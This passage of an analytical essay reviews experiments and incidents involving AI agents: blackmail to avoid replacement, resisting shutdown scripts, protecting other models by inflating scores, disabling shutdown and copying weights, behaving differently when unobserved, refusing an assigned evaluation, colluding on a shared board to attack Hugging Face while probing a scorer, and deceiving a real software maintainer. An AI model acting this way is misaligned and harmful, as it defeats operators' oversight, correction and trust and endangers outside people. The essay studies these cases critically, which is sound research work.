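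Anthropic then published a fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tested sixteen models from several developers. In the main version of the scene, the model faced replacement and had a goal that clashed with the company's new plans. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

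A motive in such a test could come from the prompt (the text researchers give the model), from training, or from the model's own reasoning about how to achieve something else. In the main version, the prompt gave the model a goal and the emails described a threat to it, so blackmail could have been a means to that goal. Lynch and colleagues therefore ran another version in which they removed the goal and the conflict with it, and told each model that its replacement would have exactly the same aims. Most models still resorted to blackmail.

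In their written reasoning in these runs, some models argued that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Some distrusted the claim that the new system shared their aims, or distrusted the executive because of his affair. Others simply wrote remarks such as "Self-preservation is critical", or cited ethical rules that didn't exist. Lynch and colleagues suspected the cause was a combination of a real desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the set-up. The prompt can't fully explain what the models did, because it no longer gave them a goal that blackmail would serve. But the results don't distinguish a wish to survive from a habit of writing what a threatened machine in a story would do.

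Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the scene was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is the opposite of what one might expect from a model that is merely acting out a story. If those conclusions were sincere, tests will understate the danger whenever a model recognises them. But the researchers didn't assign the conclusions at random, so something in some runs may have led the model both to treat the scene as real and to choose blackmail.

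Summerfield and colleagues objected that the researchers had built the scene to produce the result. The researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that they had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment shows that the models can choose blackmail without anyone telling them to, but the 96 per cent rate in this scene is weak evidence of the rate in other situations.

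Later work supports that caution. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind traced most of the earlier blackmail and sabotage to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing. DeepMind also found that businesses almost never write such prompts. DeepMind's explanation is hard to reconcile with the blackmail that Lynch and colleagues saw when no goal was stated, unless differences in the models or the rest of the scenario account for it. If DeepMind is right, most of the motive came from the prompt, though the models came up with the idea of using blackmail to act on it.

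### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested something closer to Russell's coffee robot. By Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

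Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He finds it more interesting that plain instructions didn't always work. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent of runs in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. When they said the instruction took priority over all others, the figure fell to 2 per cent.

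Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter wording. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. One would not expect a settled wish to survive to depend so heavily on where a sentence appears. The researchers considered both survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions, but thought that these "can't be the whole explanation".

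Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, repeated the experiment in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they changed the instructions to say clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. The models also always complied when asked to shut down only after finishing the problems, so that the shutdown didn't conflict with the task.

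According to Thorstad, resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model with a strong desire to survive should have resisted more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accepted that the models could still have a weak desire to survive that their habit of following instructions overrides.

Discussing the results, one of the researchers compared the test to an escape room. The maths problems were trivial, and then a dramatic warning appeared. A player who finds the key to the next door, then hears a voice say that taking it will end the game, may assume the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning often included the question of whether getting past the shutdown was the real test.

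The discussion then turned to whether the result counted for or against instrumental convergence. One of the researchers distinguished two versions of the idea. In the narrow version, a model resists shutdown because it would be unable to finish its current task. In the general version, training has made the model protect itself whatever its task. He thought the narrow version explained everything in the experiment. A critic answered that Omohundro's argument required only the narrow version, because each new copy of a model can work out for itself that staying on helps with whatever it has been told to do. The same behaviour will therefore keep appearing without any lasting drive.

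The critic is right about Omohundro's argument, but the researcher's distinction matters for preventing the resistance. If the goal comes from the prompt, a developer can add a limit to the prompt and tell the model that it takes priority over the goal. If training has given the model a lasting goal of its own, that instruction may not help. The critic doubted that anyone could list every harmful shortcut in a prompt, the same objection Mallah made to LeCun in 2019. The researchers agreed that clarifying the instructions was "a sticking plaster", useful for finding the cause in this experiment.

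A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley helps to explain why the clearer wording worked. In Thorstad's account of it, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, or make someone less or more likely to press it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button. A model that obeys the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" does care about interfering, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

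Thorstad concludes that these experiments give little support to the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. No model in the experiment was about to do serious harm, and once the instructions were clear, Grok 4 accounted for most of the remaining resistance. He is right that a model's behaviour during a maths quiz is poor evidence of what it would do when about to cause a catastrophe. But the three models that resisted most before the instructions were clarified were also the three most capable, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

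The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* also uses ambiguous instructions to explain the blackmail experiments. That explanation is harder to defend here, because Anthropic also added explicit safety warnings to those prompts and some models still blackmailed. A model that reads "do not harm anyone" and then blackmails someone may have misjudged which instruction takes priority, but the instruction itself was clear.

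### Protecting another model

In the spring of 2026, researchers at two University of California campuses reported a result that instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict. As Kahn describes it, Dawn Song's team gave seven models the job of assessing another AI model or managing its files at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompt included no instruction to prevent the shutdown and no emphasis on the importance of the task.

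All seven models sometimes protected the other model by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, or copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a history of working well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent. Some models graded honestly when they thought people were watching and cheated when they thought nobody was. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do the job, called the shutdown "unethical", and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

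Protecting the other model meant doing the assigned task badly, so these models were not protecting it as a means to that task. Their motive, if they had one, must have come from training or from cues in the scene. Song said her team didn't know the cause. The possibilities they listed were role-play, patterns copied from training text, safety training that had made the idea of harm too broad, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Claude Haiku's ethical language best fits the safety training explanation. The company's name, OpenBrain, might also have been a cue, because it is the name of the fictional developer in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025 in which AI systems deceive their makers.

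The other model's presence also affected how the tested models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when another model was present and in 1 per cent when it was alone. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning included a concern that its partner would "lose its partner". A model that wanted to survive for its own sake should have resisted shutdown in both conditions. The behaviour looks more like a role the model takes up when the scenario includes a relationship, though an operator would have just as much trouble switching it off.

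### Clever Hans and the dessert test

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments and believed they were close to holding conversations with animals. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, just as the owner of a horse called Clever Hans had unknowingly cued it to stop tapping when it reached the answer to a sum. Nim also produced long strings of signs with no grammar, such as repeated requests for an orange.

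They made four complaints about the newer research. Many studies had no proper control condition, few had a theory of what would count as scheming, and researchers described the results in language that assumed beliefs and desires. Much of the evidence also consisted of anecdotes. For example, people often repeat that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing because the model couldn't.

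Summerfield and colleagues also use the example of a study in which models played against a strong chess program. o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which they accepted as cheating. But the study also counted an unexpected move as a possible trick to confuse the opponent, when the model may simply have played badly.

Their best suggestion is to repeat the shutdown experiments with a harmless story. A model told both to finish its task and to shut down may waver between the two. It might waver just as much if it were told to recommend one dessert while its information favoured another. If so, the experiments would show how models handle conflicting orders, and only the story would make the results frightening. DeepMind's changes to the instructions and the Californian comparison with and without a second model are both controls of the sort they wanted. DeepMind's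 changes removed most of the evidence for a survival drive, while the Californian comparison found a large effect that still needs explaining.

Summerfield and colleagues also compared a language model to an actor. An actor who plays a gangster may threaten and betray people on stage, but this doesn't show what he believes or how he behaves at home. The comparison is a good reason not to infer lasting desires from a test. But it has a limit, because a program connected to real computers may fail to distinguish a role from real action, as an actor can. In the summer of 2026, two groups of testers found that their models had attacked real organisations without being given a story with a villain in it.

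### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside investigators, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and most of the rest were copies of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

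OpenAI's early explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated this in July. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer, the program that marked the exercises, worked. Design mistakes had made between 30 and 40 per cent of the exercises impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents had worked out that theirs was one of these. They had also found another way to produce the right answer, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for not using the intended method.

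They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set it up to read the record, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

METR had AI programs classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The results included the following:

| Motive that the agents expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
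| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the programs had to assign each agent one main motive, they classified about 60 as seeking the scorer and about 30 as seeking solutions or records. So the early explanation was partly right, but nobody could have discovered the more common motive from the break-in alone, because agents with either motive would have attacked the same company. METR's staff had no time to check the classification carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

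The prompt gave the agents the aim of passing the exercise but did not suggest the attack. It told them to use only one specified weakness in one target and said that other approaches would fail. The agents reasoned their way from that aim to the scorer, and from the scorer to Hugging Face. The 66 that sought infrastructure or passwords fit Omohundro's argument about resources well. The attack is therefore good evidence that capable agents with a difficult task will look for resources and information where they have no permission to go. It is not evidence that they wanted power for its own sake, or that they would have kept wanting it after the exercise.

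Training probably contributed as well. Many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own exercises, and some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their chances. An agent that cared only about its own score would have left such risks to others, unless it already expected to fail. One agent reasoned that its prospects were close to zero and concluded "Sacrifice rational". But METR didn't find agents using others' work while contributing nothing, and many wrote of helping their "peers" or "the collective". A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so this remains the least understood part of the motive.

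The agents usually knew they were going beyond their task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). But more than 90 per cent of the agents already active on the board joined in. Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

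Bostrom told Yudkowsky in 1998 that recognising what is wrong is separate from being moved by it, but his only evidence was that some highly intelligent people had been wicked. These transcripts come from systems closer to the machines he had in mind. A defender of moral convergence can reply that a model can write "is it ethical?" in its chain of reasoning without understanding the answer. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance to an operator who hopes that a clever agent will restrain itself.

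METR acknowledged limits to its work. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents' written reasoning might also be an incomplete account of what caused their behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues had warned about this the year before, citing an experiment in which models often changed their answers because of a hint but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

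### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised actions on the real internet, 19 in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

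In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent keeping up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

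AISI said the agents behaved this way because they were trying to solve the challenge, and deceiving people was one of the routes they found. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding the intended limits. But in other runs agents exceeded them even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so that mistake is only part of the explanation. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone either, and AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. But the ExploitGym agents did have instructions limiting their methods and spent days trying to get round them, so the missing instruction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

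In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what AISI's agents did "genie behavior". A genie in a story grants a wish in a way the person never wanted, and needs no grudge to do so. The name suits what AISI found and the kind of harm Clemmensen had in mind in 1996. It fits the Californian models less well, because they neglected their assigned task in order to protect another machine.

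The numbers also allow a rough comparison between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the prompt alone had produced the behaviour, the shares should have been more similar. The difference suggests that something about Mythos 5 mattered, perhaps its training or simply its greater ability to find such routes. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity. Also, 44 runs without an incident are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

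AISI could not say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It may have thought, at least some of the time, that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In that case its behaviour would be weaker evidence of a willingness to deceive people, though the danger to the maintainer would have been the same.

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had given the agents internet access, as evaluators commonly did, to find out what the models could do at their best. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The test was meant to measure ability, but it became dangerous because AISI had relied on the models' training to govern their motives. AISI has since decided to limit internet access in such tests and to watch the agents while they run,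 on the principle that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.
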